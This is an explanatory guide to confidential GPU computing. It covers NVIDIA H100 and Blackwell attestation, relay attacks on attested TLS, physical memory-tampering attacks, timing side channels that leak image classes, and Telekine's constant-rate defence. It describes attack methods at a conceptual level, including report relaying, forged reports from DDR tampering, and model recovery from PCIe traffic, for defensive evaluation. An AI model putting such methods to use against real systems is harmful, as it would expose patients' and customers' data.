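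The firewall clearly blocks a lot, but the scan can't show that it blocks enough. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most registers do, so nobody outside the company can tell whether any of the 1,042 open fields reveals something about a customer's job. Some of them have to stay open so that the host can manage the GPU. A zero may mean either that the firewall hid a register or that there was nothing at that address. The program only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can still write to. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the open fields are for.

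The firewall also blocks the host from the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory and holds the model and the photographs. This region plays the same role as the protected region in Graviton. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has accessed the region, the GPU blocks that engine from all memory outside it. A faulty GPU kernel therefore can't write a plaintext photograph where the host can read it. Data can leave the region through a copy engine, which encrypts it first.

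### Checking the GPU

The GPU is running, but the clinic has no proof yet that it is a real H100 in confidential mode. The proof depends on two keys. NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each chip during manufacturing. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key.

A program called the verifier runs inside the CVM and checks the GPU. Gu and colleagues and Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe much the same procedure:

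1. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The GPU puts the nonce in a report and signs the report with its attestation key.
3. The verifier collects five certificates that link the attestation key to NVIDIA. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver.
4. It checks each signature in the chain, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
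5. It checks the signature on the report.
6. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for those versions.
7. It compares the measurements in the report with the reference values.

The nonce shows that the GPU made the report after the verifier asked for it. Without one, the host could keep a good report from last month and present it after loading different firmware.

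The certificate chain starts with the attestation key's certificate, which the device identity key signs. The next certificate identifies the device, and the others belong to the part of NVIDIA that provisioned it, the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root authority. The root certificate is self-signed, so anyone could make one. If the verifier accepted the driver's root certificate, a compromised driver could supply a complete false chain. The verifier therefore discards it and uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate.

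If someone extracts the key from a GPU, every signature made with that key remains mathematically valid, and the only remedy is for NVIDIA to revoke the GPU's certificate. The host controls the network and can block the revocation check, so the verifier has to treat a missing answer as a failure.

The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The reference measurements come in signed files with their own certificate chain, and the verifier again supplies the root. If any measurement doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU isn't in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

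Published accounts disagree about whether session keys are available before attestation. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. In the H100 sequence that Gu and colleagues traced, the driver and GPU agree on keys first, and attestation controls the move to the ready state. Either way, the clinic shouldn't send a photograph until attestation has succeeded.

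### Checking the CPU and GPU together

The verifier that checks the GPU runs inside the CVM, so a host that has tampered with the CVM's software could make the verifier approve any GPU. The clinic therefore also needs a report on the CVM from the CPU. The GPU check is still necessary, because a genuine CVM can have an unprotected GPU attached to it.

Intel or AMD hardware signs the report on the CVM, and NVIDIA hardware signs the one on the GPU. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* examined whether attestation could cover both parts of a Google Cloud machine, using Intel's attestation service for the CVM and NVIDIA's for the GPU. Two valid reports don't prove that the GPU is attached to the CVM, because the host could show the clinic a report from a real H100 in another rack.

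Schambach and colleagues have the CVM's software collect the GPU's report. The CPU's report covers that software, so the clinic can confirm that the software will query the GPU actually attached to the CVM. The CVM sends both reports to a separate service that runs in its own TEE, which the clinic has already checked. If both reports satisfy the clinic's policy, the service gives the CVM a signing key. Software in the CVM then hashes the running machine-learning program and signs the hash. The service releases the keys to the clinic's data only if the program also matches the policy.

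The last check protects against administrators of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command line with full privileges inside a running CVM, and the reports on the CVM and the GPU would still be valid. Releasing keys only to the approved program keeps them from the administrator, and ENCLAVEX also turns off the guest system's tools for dumping memory. The clinic should ask who can log in to its CVM, because neither hardware report shows this.

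### Sending the first photograph

The photograph is encrypted with a copy engine's key for transfers to the GPU and placed in a staging buffer. The copy engine fetches it, checks the tag, and decrypts it into the protected region. The scores come back the same way, encrypted with the key for the opposite direction.

Asad and Grunseid observed these transfers on NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU. While 8.25 gibibytes moved from the GPU to the CVM, they counted 17,505 calls to the decryption software, each covering about 517 kilobytes, which matched the size of the staging buffer. If transfers from the CVM to the GPU use the same size, the clinic's 600-kilobyte photograph would cross in two pieces.

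The clinic must also send GPU kernels, their parameters, and launch settings. Gu and colleagues could see which keys NVIDIA's CUDA software requests, but the code that launches kernels is closed source. They infer that it must encrypt this information and let the GPU fetch it, but could not confirm this. They found that some metadata on other paths between the CVM and the GPU stays readable.

When the job ends, the GPU has to remove the data left behind. The driver sends signed commands to SEC2 to overwrite memory as it becomes free. SEC2 can also reset the GPU, deleting the session keys and wiping the memory before the host regains access. Having the GPU's maker build the TEE is an advantage here, because Zhu and colleagues had to write their own cleaning programs for HETEE and still could not reach everything.

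### From Hopper to Blackwell

The first software for confidential H100s allowed only one GPU per CVM. The clearest change in later releases is a mode called Protected PCIe, which allows several. Gu and colleagues report, from an NVIDIA presentation, that this mode encrypts traffic over PCIe but, for speed, not over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. NVLink carries parts of the model's calculations from one GPU to another, so someone who could tap it or its switches might read or change that data.

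Blackwell encrypts traffic between GPUs over NVLink. Gu and colleagues described this as a feature NVIDIA was expected to add, and Asad and Grunseid had it running on a server with eight B200s in June 2026. This gives a customer with a model too large for one GPU a good reason to choose Blackwell over Hopper, but it doesn't matter to a customer using only one.

Blackwell is also supposed to support trusted I/O, which would let the GPU read and write a CVM's private memory directly. The CVM would first check the GPU's identity and firmware, and the hardware at each end of the PCIe link would then encrypt the traffic. Intel's version is called TDX Connect and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. Trusted I/O would remove the staging buffer, and with it the risk that a programmer forgets to encrypt something before putting it there. It needs support from the CPU, the GPU and the operating system.

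Trusted I/O was not ready in the first half of 2026. With driver 590, Hopper and Blackwell both supported only encrypted transfers through staging buffers, according to NVIDIA release notes cited by Gu and colleagues. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption with version 6.19 in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid still found staging buffers with the newer driver 595. A provider that advertises trusted I/O should be able to name the driver, the operating system version and the CPU that support it.

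Sources conflict on whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. On Hopper, data in GPU memory is in plaintext, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the GPU package to read it. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that Blackwell keeps data encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what it encrypts includes copies over PCIe, the command channel and NVLink, and omits GPU memory. They measured speed and did not audit security. Unless NVIDIA documents otherwise for a particular GPU, it is safer to assume that its memory holds plaintext and depends on the package for protection.

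### When the report comes from another machine

The clinic uses these checks to assess the machine that produced the reports, but it also has to know that it is connected to that machine.

Many systems use attested TLS, in which the server usually sends its attestation report during the handshake, the opening exchange where both sides agree on encryption keys. In a relay attack, the clinic connects to an attacker's machine that has no TEE. The attacker forwards the clinic's nonce to a genuine CVM elsewhere and passes the signed report back. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the measurements match, so the clinic sends its photographs to the attacker.

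A related problem is diversion, in which the clinic reaches a different server from the one it wanted. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, traced it to protocols that send the attestation report in place of the server's usual TLS certificate. Without that certificate, the clinic can use the report to identify the software, but not the server running it.

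To prevent relaying, the report has to contain something that ties it to one connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven ways of doing this. Four used a single value:

- a random number that the client sends in the TLS handshake
- a nonce that the client sends for attestation
- a value that TLS can derive before the key exchange is complete
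- the server's public key

The other three combined these values. Sardar and colleagues found that all seven methods were open to relay attacks. They modelled each method in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exist within the model.

The main difficulty is that the server sends its report before TLS has derived the key that will protect the photographs, so the report can't refer to that key. None of the four values is a secret that only the two ends of the connection know. An attacker can copy a nonce into a request to another machine. Including the server's public key is better, because the attacker then also needs the matching private key, but this fails if the private key leaks.

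This requirement makes the attack harder. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes an attacker who may be able to extract the temporary private key that a server uses for TLS. Sardar and colleagues point out that a key can also be weak from the start. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while signalling success, and an attestation report doesn't show how the software generated its keys.

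The entry covers only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for confidential machine learning, but the problem is wider. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges that Cocos AI was vulnerable and names Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a demonstration project of the Confidential Computing Consortium alongside it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) adds that Meta uses Private Processing for WhatsApp.

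Sardar and colleagues first notified a vendor in October 2025, but most public responses came in the summer of 2026. The Consortium's project was declared vulnerable on 17 July and archived five days later. On 4 September, Privasys, which makes software for attested connections, moved attestation from during the handshake to after it.

Cocos AI changed its protocol, and Oina and Miladinovic announced in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that the new version achieves "Level 2 binding". In the scheme used by Sardar and colleagues, this means that the report is tied to the key protecting the handshake. The stronger level 3 ties it to the key protecting the application's data. Cocos AI published two further advisories in August, both rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. One concerned a plain programming error on AMD machines, where the software could accept a report even if the field for tying it to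 the connection was empty.

It is less clear whether Contrast is still vulnerable. OffSeq (2026), a site that republishes vulnerability records, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-100835, affecting only versions before 1.16.0. But a September draft by Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's AI as vulnerable. That draft is a work in progress, although the underlying research passed peer review for the ESORICS security conference.

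The researchers broke a way of combining attestation with TLS, but not the hardware or the signatures on its reports. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* draws this distinction in response to headlines claiming that the core of confidential computing is broken and may have no fix. The distinction is right, though Anjuna sells confidential computing software and so has an interest in disputing those headlines.

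As a remedy, Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. By then both ends share a secret unique to that connection, and the server can include a value derived from it in the report, so that the report fails on any other connection. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar said that this approach was still undergoing formal analysis. Knowing that a provider uses attested TLS isn't enough, so a customer can also ask when attestation takes place and which secret ties the report to the connection.

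### When someone tampers with the server

Relaying uses an honest report from the wrong machine. Physical attacks on server memory can produce a dishonest report with a valid signature.

TEE.fail, published in 2025, extracted secret keys by passively tapping DDR5, the current type of server memory. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone who holds such a key can sign a report for a machine with no protection. TEE.fail also showed that stolen CPU keys could undermine the checks on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

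DDRop, the device that makes a server's memory ignore writes, is smaller and works at the memory's normal speed. De Meulemeester and colleagues say its parts cost $159, excluding labour and development. Installing it takes a few minutes of physical access to the server, and the rest of the attack runs in software. They say an attacker might get that access through dishonest data-centre staff, tampering during delivery or legal compulsion.

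They demonstrated two attacks on Intel TDX. In the first, a CVM with a backdoor obtained a valid report containing the measurements of a legitimate program. This also worked in principle against TDX's stronger memory-integrity setting. In the second, they switched a victim's CVM into debug mode, which let the host read its memory without changing its attestation status. The second attack applied only to the default setting, and each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They told Intel and AMD before publishing.

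A forged CPU report defeats the joint check even if the GPU is genuine. The GPU's report would be accurate, and the firewall and encryption would work, but the GPU would share its keys with a CVM that the attacker controls. The photographs would reach that CVM before the GPU.

The damage can also spread beyond the tampered server. According to OffSeq, older versions of Contrast accepted a correct report from any machine. An attacker who could intercept network traffic therefore needed physical control of only one TEE server, which could then impersonate a server in a well-guarded data centre.

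Sardar and colleagues conclude from severity scores that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. CVE-2026-33697 has a score of 7.5, while BadRAM, an earlier physical attack on memory, has 5.3. The comparison is a little unfair because the scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that need physical access. For a customer who worries about the data centre's staff, a physical attack may be the greater danger.

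One defence is to accept attestation reports only from particular machines. A report can include the CPU's identifier, so the clinic could keep a list of identifiers for servers in buildings it trusts. This would stop an attacker from substituting a server from elsewhere, but not from tampering with one on the list. The clinic also needs a reliable source for the list. Participants in the internet standards group working on attested TLS have asked how a customer is supposed to get the legitimate identifiers. If the only source is the cloud provider, the clinic must trust the company it wanted to check.

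## What the timing of GPU commands reveals

The host may still see when the GPU finishes each piece of work, even if the clinic's attestation is sound and its CVM encrypts everything it exchanges with the GPU. In their 2020 paper on Telekine, Hunt and colleagues measured how much those times reveal. Their experiment is probably the most direct published evidence that encryption alone doesn't keep a photograph secret.

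### What the host can time

In their conference talk, Hunt and colleagues explain that the host gets a kernel's running time by measuring from its start to the interrupt that marks its end. With roughly one kernel per layer, the host gets several dozen running times from a single pass through ResNet-50.

Turning off the interrupts wouldn't be enough. A kernel often has to wait for the previous kernel's results, so the time of its launch can show when the previous kernel finished. If the GPU fetches each launch command only after finishing the previous kernel, the host can also infer the pace of the kernels from how often the encrypted contents of the command queue change, even though it can't read the commands.

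### Guessing the class of an image

Hunt and colleagues used AMD GPUs to run images through a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They recorded when each kernel finished, then trained a second model, the timing model, to predict an image's class from those times alone.

The timing model's scores come from five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the measurements into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until every part has been the test set. The model is therefore always scored on measurements it did not train on.

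| Number of classes | Accuracy of the timing model | Accuracy of random guessing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 55% | 33% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 42% | 25% | 1.7 |
| 30 | over 6.3% | 3.3% | over 1.9 |

The last row follows from the paper's statement that the model was more than 1.9 times as accurate as guessing, even with 30 classes. An accuracy of about 6% is almost useless for identifying one image, but it shows that the timings carry information.

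The two-class result matters more to the clinic. Suppose one photograph in ten shows a melanoma, and a timing model is right 78% of the time on both melanomas and harmless moles. Out of 100 photographs, it would flag about 8 of the 10 melanomas and 20 of the 90 moles. A flagged photograph would have a 28% chance of showing a melanoma, compared with 10% for a photograph picked at random. This is much too uncertain to be a diagnosis, but it still reveals information about a patient that the clinic meant to keep secret.

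Nobody has tested this on skin photographs. Hunt and colleagues don't say which ImageNet classes they compared, and the choice could affect the result a lot. Two kinds of mole look much more alike than a dog and a lorry, so their times may also be more similar.

The attacker can train the timing model on their own images, without the clinic's photographs or the network's training data. They presumably need to time the same network on similar hardware. A host has the hardware, and anyone can download ResNet-50. A company that keeps its network private would be a harder target.

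### Why the total time predicted little

Hunt and colleagues also trained a timing model on the total running time of each inference. It did little better than random guessing.

They attribute the success of the per-kernel version to features. Some layers respond to particular features of an image, so the time that a layer takes may indicate whether a feature is present. Adding up the times throws most of this away. Here is an invented example with three layers and times in microseconds:

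```
              layer 1   layer 2   layer 3   total
photograph A      101       100        99     300
photograph B       99       100       101     300
```

The host can tell the two photographs apart by how long the first or third layer takes, but not by the total time. Random delays probably make images even harder to tell apart by total time, because the total includes the delays of every kernel and the differences between images are small.

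Total inference time can still be useful to someone who can measure it enough times. In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) timed networks on Intel CPUs using PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library. From these totals, they identified which of ten classes the images belonged to with 99.35% accuracy. This doesn't contradict the Telekine result, because each prediction used 50,000 timings, 500 for each of 100 images from the same class. The host can't time the clinic's photographs repeatedly, because the clinic sends each one once and the counters on the encrypted link prevent the host from replaying it.

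### Batches of images

Services often send images to the GPU in batches, because this uses the hardware more efficiently. Each kernel then processes the whole batch, and the host can't time any single image. This hides individual images to some extent, but it can also make the overall leak worse.

Hunt and colleagues built batches of 32 images from four classes. In each batch, a fixed share of the images came from one target class, and the rest came at random from the other three. The timing model predicted the target class. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

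| Share of the batch from the target class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 29.3% |
| 40% | 33.0% |
| 60% | 41.0% |
| 80% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 56.1% |
| 100% | 65.4% |

Accuracy was 42% with a single image and four classes, so a batch of images all from one class leaks much more than one image does. Hunt and colleagues say this is because a larger batch performs more operations, which amplifies the differences in time, and because it averages out unusual images that would mislead the timing model.

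The first row deserves less weight. At 25%, eight images come from the target class and 24 from the other three, or about eight from each, so the target class hardly stands out. Hunt and colleagues count 29.3% as better than guessing, but they don't give the number of test batches, and the difference could be due to chance.

For the clinic, the contents of a batch matter more than its size. A batch that mixes many patients with different conditions is near the top of the table, while one with 32 photographs of the same patient's rash is near the bottom, where the host needs to learn only one thing.

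### The proposed cause

Although an ordinary matrix multiplication performs the same number of steps whatever numbers are in the matrices, Hunt and colleagues believe the image affects the time because the speed of some GPU operations depends on the values. They think the operation responsible is probably multiplication by zero.

To test this, they repeated the experiment with three versions of the network: a trained one with no zero weights, a random one with 0.2% zero weights, and one with only zero weights. The timing model did best on the random network and slightly worse on the trained one. It was close to guessing on the all-zero network.

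The all-zero result is good evidence that the leak comes from values computed inside the network. If every weight is zero, the first layer turns all photographs into the same output, and every later layer does identical work. However, this would remove timing differences from any operation whose speed depends on its data, so the test can't show that multiplication by zero is the cause. The weights are also the same for every photograph, so zeros among them can't distinguish one photograph from another. If zeros are the cause, the important ones are probably in the data that passes between layers, where the network replaces negative numbers with zero, but the paper doesn't count those.

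The zero explanation looks doubtful on NVIDIA hardware. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse multiplied 2,048 by 2,048 matrices on an A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. They varied the values, including the share of zeros, and kept the sizes fixed. Power draw changed by up to 38%, but the average running time for each number format stayed the same to within about a microsecond.

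They had chosen a matrix size that did not keep pushing the GPU into throttling, which means lowering its clock speed to limit heat and power. When a GPU does throttle, the values in the matrices can affect timing indirectly, through power use. Ujeniya describes in a blog post how an NVIDIA A40 lowered its clock speed during matrix multiplication, and how its speed then depended on the contents of the matrices, with random numbers the slowest. It is unknown whether this effect contributed to the AMD result, and neither of these tests tried to recover an image.

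The CPU leak is much better understood. Shukla and colleagues timed each layer separately and traced most of the difference to max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest number in each small window of data. PyTorch's code went through the window and updated a stored maximum whenever it found a larger number. It made four updates for a window containing 1, 2, 3 and 9 in that order but only one for 9, 1, 2 and 3, so the first window took longer even though the maximum was 9 in both. When the researchers replaced max pooling with average pooling, the timings of those layers distinguished fewer than half of the pairs of classes, down from all of them. They fixed the leak with two extra lines of code and reported it to Meta, which acknowledged it.

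### How far the result carries

The Telekine experiment covers one network on one maker's GPUs. Hunt and colleagues used MXNet, a deep-learning library, on version 1.8 of ROCm, AMD's software for GPU computing, and saw similar results on version 2.9. Their server had consumer Radeon RX Vega 64 cards. They report that the attack was much less powerful on NVIDIA GPUs in preliminary tests, but give no figures. This is a serious limitation for anyone renting a confidential GPU today, because GPU-CC runs on NVIDIA hardware and the 78% figure can't be taken as the leak from an H100.

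The attack they describe uses completion events as the operating system sees them, but they monitored a function in the GPU's user-level runtime because that was easier to implement. In a CVM, that runtime is inside the protected machine, where the host can't watch it. The host would have to rely on interrupts or traffic, which may give noisier times. The experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the attack would lose.

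They also didn't have a GPU TEE to attack, because nobody had built one by 2020. They argue that the timing model never uses the contents of a message, so encrypting the contents doesn't affect the model. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a real TEE adds encryption work, which might change the times.

No published study appears to have replicated the experiment, on AMD or any other GPU, in the nearly seven years since. The principle is still sound, because a host that can time individual kernels can learn something about the data if the kernels' speed depends on it. But the experiment's numbers are poorly supported, and how much a host would learn on current hardware is an open question. A provider or NVIDIA could answer it with fairly little effort.

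More recent research has focused on language models, some of which are designed to do different work for different inputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text activates only some parts of the network, and *MoEcho* (2025) uses the pattern of activation to recover information about users' prompts and answers. Speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several words ahead and keeps only those that pass a check, has a similar weakness. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, cites work that identified users' queries with over 90% accuracy from the sizes of network packets and the boundaries between rounds of drafting. *SparSEEty* (2026) extracts text from servers that exploit sparsity, saving work where a network's values are zero or close to it. These leaks don't depend on a quirk of AMD's hardware, so they are likely to outlast any one generation of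 GPUs.

### Recovering the network from bus traffic

In the same year as Telekine, two other teams used traffic between a CPU and a GPU to steal the neural network instead of the image. Both assumed an attacker with physical access to the machine, such as a customer who bought a device containing a company's private model.

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) attached a commercial protocol analyser to the PCIe link of three NVIDIA GPUs and recorded the unencrypted packets during one inference. The 1% to 2% of packets that were useful contained the kernels, commands and weights. From these, they rebuilt complete copies of three image-recognition networks, including a ResNet, within 5 to 17 minutes. The copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

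*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) recovered only a network's structure, meaning the order, types and approximate sizes of its layers. It used the time between each kernel's launch and completion, the amount of memory the kernel read and wrote, and the memory addresses it accessed. The predicted sequence of layers needed about four corrections per 100 layers for ResNet34 and about 14 for the more complicated NASNet. The structure of a public network like the clinic's is already known, but recovering a private network's structure helps an attacker design images that fool the network. In one test, such images succeeded 75.9% of the time with the recovered structure and at most 25.5% when the attacker knew nothing about the network's design.

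Gu and colleagues write that encrypting the memory and PCIe buses makes this kind of recovery "more challenging". Hermes can't work at all if the packets are encrypted, because it has to read them. Hu and colleagues assumed that DeepSniffer's attacker could not read the data, and say that the method works even if the data is encrypted. The memory addresses it uses are harder to get on an H100, whose memory is inside the GPU package, than on the card they tested. Encryption alone does not hide the time between a kernel's launch and its completion.

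## How Telekine makes GPU commands independent of the data

A host can guess at an image from kernel timings because the timing of traffic between CPU and GPU depends on the computation. If a kernel runs long, its interrupt comes late, and so does the next launch or copy. Telekine, which Hunt and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and VMware Research presented in 2020, aims to make the host see the same messages at the same times whatever the image. It doesn't change the kernels, which may still take longer for one photograph than for another.

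### Fixed sizes at fixed times

Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2019) set out the principle a year earlier in *Isolation and Beyond*. To show what encryption leaves exposed, they cite researchers who used the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to work out which film someone was streaming.

The remedy is to send messages on a schedule that does not depend on the secret. The sender transmits a fixed-size message after every interval. It splits data that is too long, pads data that is too short, and sends only padding when there is no data. Because every message is encrypted, nobody along the route can tell padding from data.

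In the Telekine paper's example, a program sends 8 kilobytes every 5 milliseconds, which uses 1.6 megabytes per second of bandwidth whether or not the program has anything to transmit. A program with short, urgent messages could instead send 4 kilobytes every 2.5 milliseconds, which uses the same bandwidth and halves the longest wait. An observer can tell the two schedules apart and so learns which program is running, but learns nothing about its data.

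Adding random noise to the timing seems to require less overhead than a fixed schedule, but it only makes guessing harder by an unknown amount. Hunt and colleagues considered adding noise to the clocks that attackers use and called it "entirely insufficient", because an attacker can filter the noise out. A fixed schedule leaves the observer nothing to filter. Filtering generally means averaging over many measurements, and the clinic sends each photograph only once, so noise might help it more than most users.

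*NetShaper* (2023) notes that constant-rate traffic is secure but wastes bandwidth or adds delay when a program's traffic comes in bursts. NetShaper's own method is differentially private, so it limits what an observer can learn without reducing it to zero. Telekine takes the stricter approach of sending traffic at a constant rate. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that this is an old idea. Their contribution is a way to apply it to GPU programs, whose commands must run in a particular order.

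### Moving the application to the client

In the clinic's original setup, the application, the GPU libraries and the driver all ran on the rented machine. Telekine divides the work among three components:

- LibTelekine, a library that runs with the application on the client, a machine that the user trusts. It intercepts the application's GPU API calls and turns them into encrypted commands.
- The relay, an ordinary process on the cloud machine. It passes commands to the GPU and results back to the client.
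- A GPU with a TEE, which decrypts the commands and runs the kernels.

The clinic would run its application in its own building, on a computer that doesn't need a GPU. LibTelekine and the rented GPU agree on a key that the relay never gets. Telekine treats the relay almost as part of the network, so the relay needs no TEE and the clinic doesn't have to trust it.

API remoting means intercepting GPU API calls on one machine and carrying them out on another. People normally use it to share GPUs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Network Requirements for GPU API Remoting in AI Applications*, give the example of a server with 128 CPU cores and eight GPUs. If a program needs all the cores but only seven GPUs, the eighth GPU sits idle unless a program on another machine can use it. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Gleam*, use API remoting to let personal computers borrow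 GPUs from other machines on a local network. As far as Hunt and colleagues know, Telekine was the first system to use API remoting for security.

API remoting suits this purpose because all traffic between the application and the GPU already consists of well-defined commands. One library can therefore control all of it without access to the application's source code.

Telekine runs the application on the client. Putting it in a CPU TEE next to the GPU, as GPU-CC does with a CVM, would make the connection to the GPU far faster, but Hunt and colleagues decided against this because Intel and Arm exclude side channels from what their TEEs protect against. An application and its GPU libraries are large, and the host may be able to learn about the data from how they use memory and the processor. Making them data-oblivious would also require their source code. The host cannot observe the client,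 which the clinic has to trust anyway because it holds the photographs.

This reasoning still applies in 2026, since SEV-SNP's threat model also excludes side channels. If a CPU TEE ever prevents them, LibTelekine could run there instead of on the client.

The disadvantage is that the GPU is far from the program that calls it, while GPU libraries are designed for a GPU at the other end of a short PCIe link. Xu and colleagues counted about 18,000 API calls in one sampling step of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. If each call had to wait for a reply over a connection with a 10-millisecond round trip, that step would take about three minutes.

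Most calls don't need an immediate reply from the GPU. Wang and colleagues explain that a launch call only guarantees that the kernel will run eventually, so the application can continue as soon as it has made the call. Some other calls only query the state of the GPU, such as which device the program is using, and a library can answer these from a local copy. Telekine can therefore hold a command that needs no immediate reply until its turn in a schedule.

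### Six guarantees

Hunt and colleagues state three secrecy properties and three integrity properties:

| Type | Property | Guarantee | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Content | An observer can't read the messages | Encryption |
| Secrecy | Timing | The times at which messages leave don't depend on the input data | A fixed schedule |
| Secrecy | Size | All messages of one type have the same length | Splitting and padding |
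| Integrity | Content | The receiver detects any change to a message | A message authentication code |
| Integrity | Order | The receiver detects replayed or reordered messages | Sequence numbers |
| Integrity | Effect | Commands change the GPU's state as they would on a local GPU | Extra kernels that restore the original order |

Graviton and GPU-CC also encrypt, authenticate and number commands. Telekine adds the guarantees about timing and size. These make the guarantee about effect necessary, because rearranging commands to fit a schedule could easily change a program's results.

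Together, the integrity properties mean that the clinic gets either an error or a result that an honest provider's GPU could have produced. The host can still delay messages, or drop them and stop the job. Hunt and colleagues argue that the host learns nothing by delaying messages, because the behaviour this disturbs doesn't depend on the photograph.

### Separating launches from copies

LibTelekine first reduces the variety of commands. Xu and colleagues sort the common CUDA calls into four groups: those that query or set the GPU's state, move data, launch kernels, or wait for work to finish. Once the job is running, Telekine uses only commands that copy data or launch kernels. The GPU TEE sets up the memory and loads the kernels beforehand, and LibTelekine rewrites calls that wait for the GPU as combinations of copies and launches.

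The host can distinguish a copy from a launch even if it can't read either, because the two use different hardware. As Hunt and colleagues explain in their talk, a copy uses DMA and a launch uses MMIO. The host can also see whether a copy is going to the GPU or coming back. LibTelekine leaves these differences visible, but it keeps separate queues for launches, copies to the GPU and copies from the GPU, and sends commands from each queue on a fixed schedule, so the host always counts the same number of each kind.

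Separate queues on the client aren't enough, because the GPU also makes commands wait for each other. GPU programs put their commands into streams, and the GPU runs the commands in each stream in order. Suppose the clinic's program launches a kernel and then copies out the result on the same stream. The copy can't begin until the kernel finishes, so a host that sees the copy begin learns when the kernel ended.

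Telekine therefore replaces each of the application's streams with two GPU streams. The ExecStream runs the application's kernels, and the XferStream moves data. Commands on the XferStream never wait for commands on the ExecStream. Hunt and colleagues call the pair a data-oblivious stream.

LibTelekine then makes the commands uniform. In the prototype, every launch command takes up 320 bytes. If the standard size for copies is 1 megabyte, a 2.5-megabyte copy becomes three commands, and half of the last one is padding. The clinic's 4 kilobytes of scores are padded to a full megabyte.

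For launches, the library runs a loop like this one, and it has similar loops for copies in each direction:

```
repeat:
    if the launch queue is empty:  command = no-op
    otherwise:                     command = next launch in the queue
    wait for the next scheduled time
    send the command
```

The library chooses the command before it waits, so the time it spends on the queue doesn't affect when it sends the command. A no-op is a launch command that does nothing. When there is no data to copy, the library sends a dummy copy of the standard size. All copies pass through a fixed staging area in the unprotected part of GPU memory, so their addresses reveal nothing either. Small kernels on the GPU decrypt or encrypt the data as they move it between the staging area and protected memory.

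With Telekine, a programmer doesn't have to rewrite the earlier line of code that would otherwise reveal a lesion by copying a crop to the GPU only if the photograph shows one. The decision is made on the clinic's own computer. If there is a lesion, the crop goes into the next copy slot, and otherwise a dummy does. The extra copy might still make the whole job finish later, which is a separate problem.

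### Restoring the original order

With data and kernels on separate streams, the GPU might start ResNet-50 before the photograph arrives, or return the contents of the result buffer before the scores are in it. An ordinary stream would prevent both mistakes by making commands wait, but the host could observe that waiting.

Telekine instead makes the commands wait inside the GPU, where the host can't see the wait. It sets aside tagged buffers, areas of GPU memory that each have a slot for a tag. LibTelekine gives every transfer a buffer and a unique tag. It also adds two kernels that use these buffers, placing both in the ExecStream around the application's own kernels.

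The `copy_in` kernel delays the computation until its data arrives. It keeps checking the buffer's tag slot until the expected tag appears, then copies the data to where the application needs it. The GPU runs the ExecStream in order, so every kernel after `copy_in` waits for it to finish.

The `copy_out` kernel runs after the kernel that computes the result. It copies the result into a tagged buffer and then writes the tag. The tag must be written last, because otherwise a reader could find the right tag on a partly filled buffer. A memory barrier enforces this order by forcing the GPU to complete earlier writes before later ones.

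LibTelekine runs on the client and cannot directly detect when `copy_out` has finished. It therefore fetches the tagged buffer at the next scheduled transfer, decrypts it and checks the tag. If the tag is wrong, the library discards the data and fetches the buffer again at the following scheduled transfer. The host cannot distinguish a transfer that returns the scores from one that returns nothing useful. This repeated fetching replaces the usual completion interrupt.

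When an application needs to wait until the GPU has finished all its submitted work, LibTelekine uses a counter in GPU memory. It inserts kernels into the ExecStream, each of which adds one to the counter. Since the stream runs in order, the counter shows how many of the application's kernels have finished. The library regularly copies the counter back and blocks the application until the count reaches the right number. It uses the same method when one stream has to wait for another.

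### One photograph from start to finish

Hunt and colleagues illustrate the design with a program that makes three API calls, which copy data to the GPU, launch a kernel, and copy the result back. The version below uses the clinic's photograph as the data and treats ResNet-50 as a single kernel to keep the example short.

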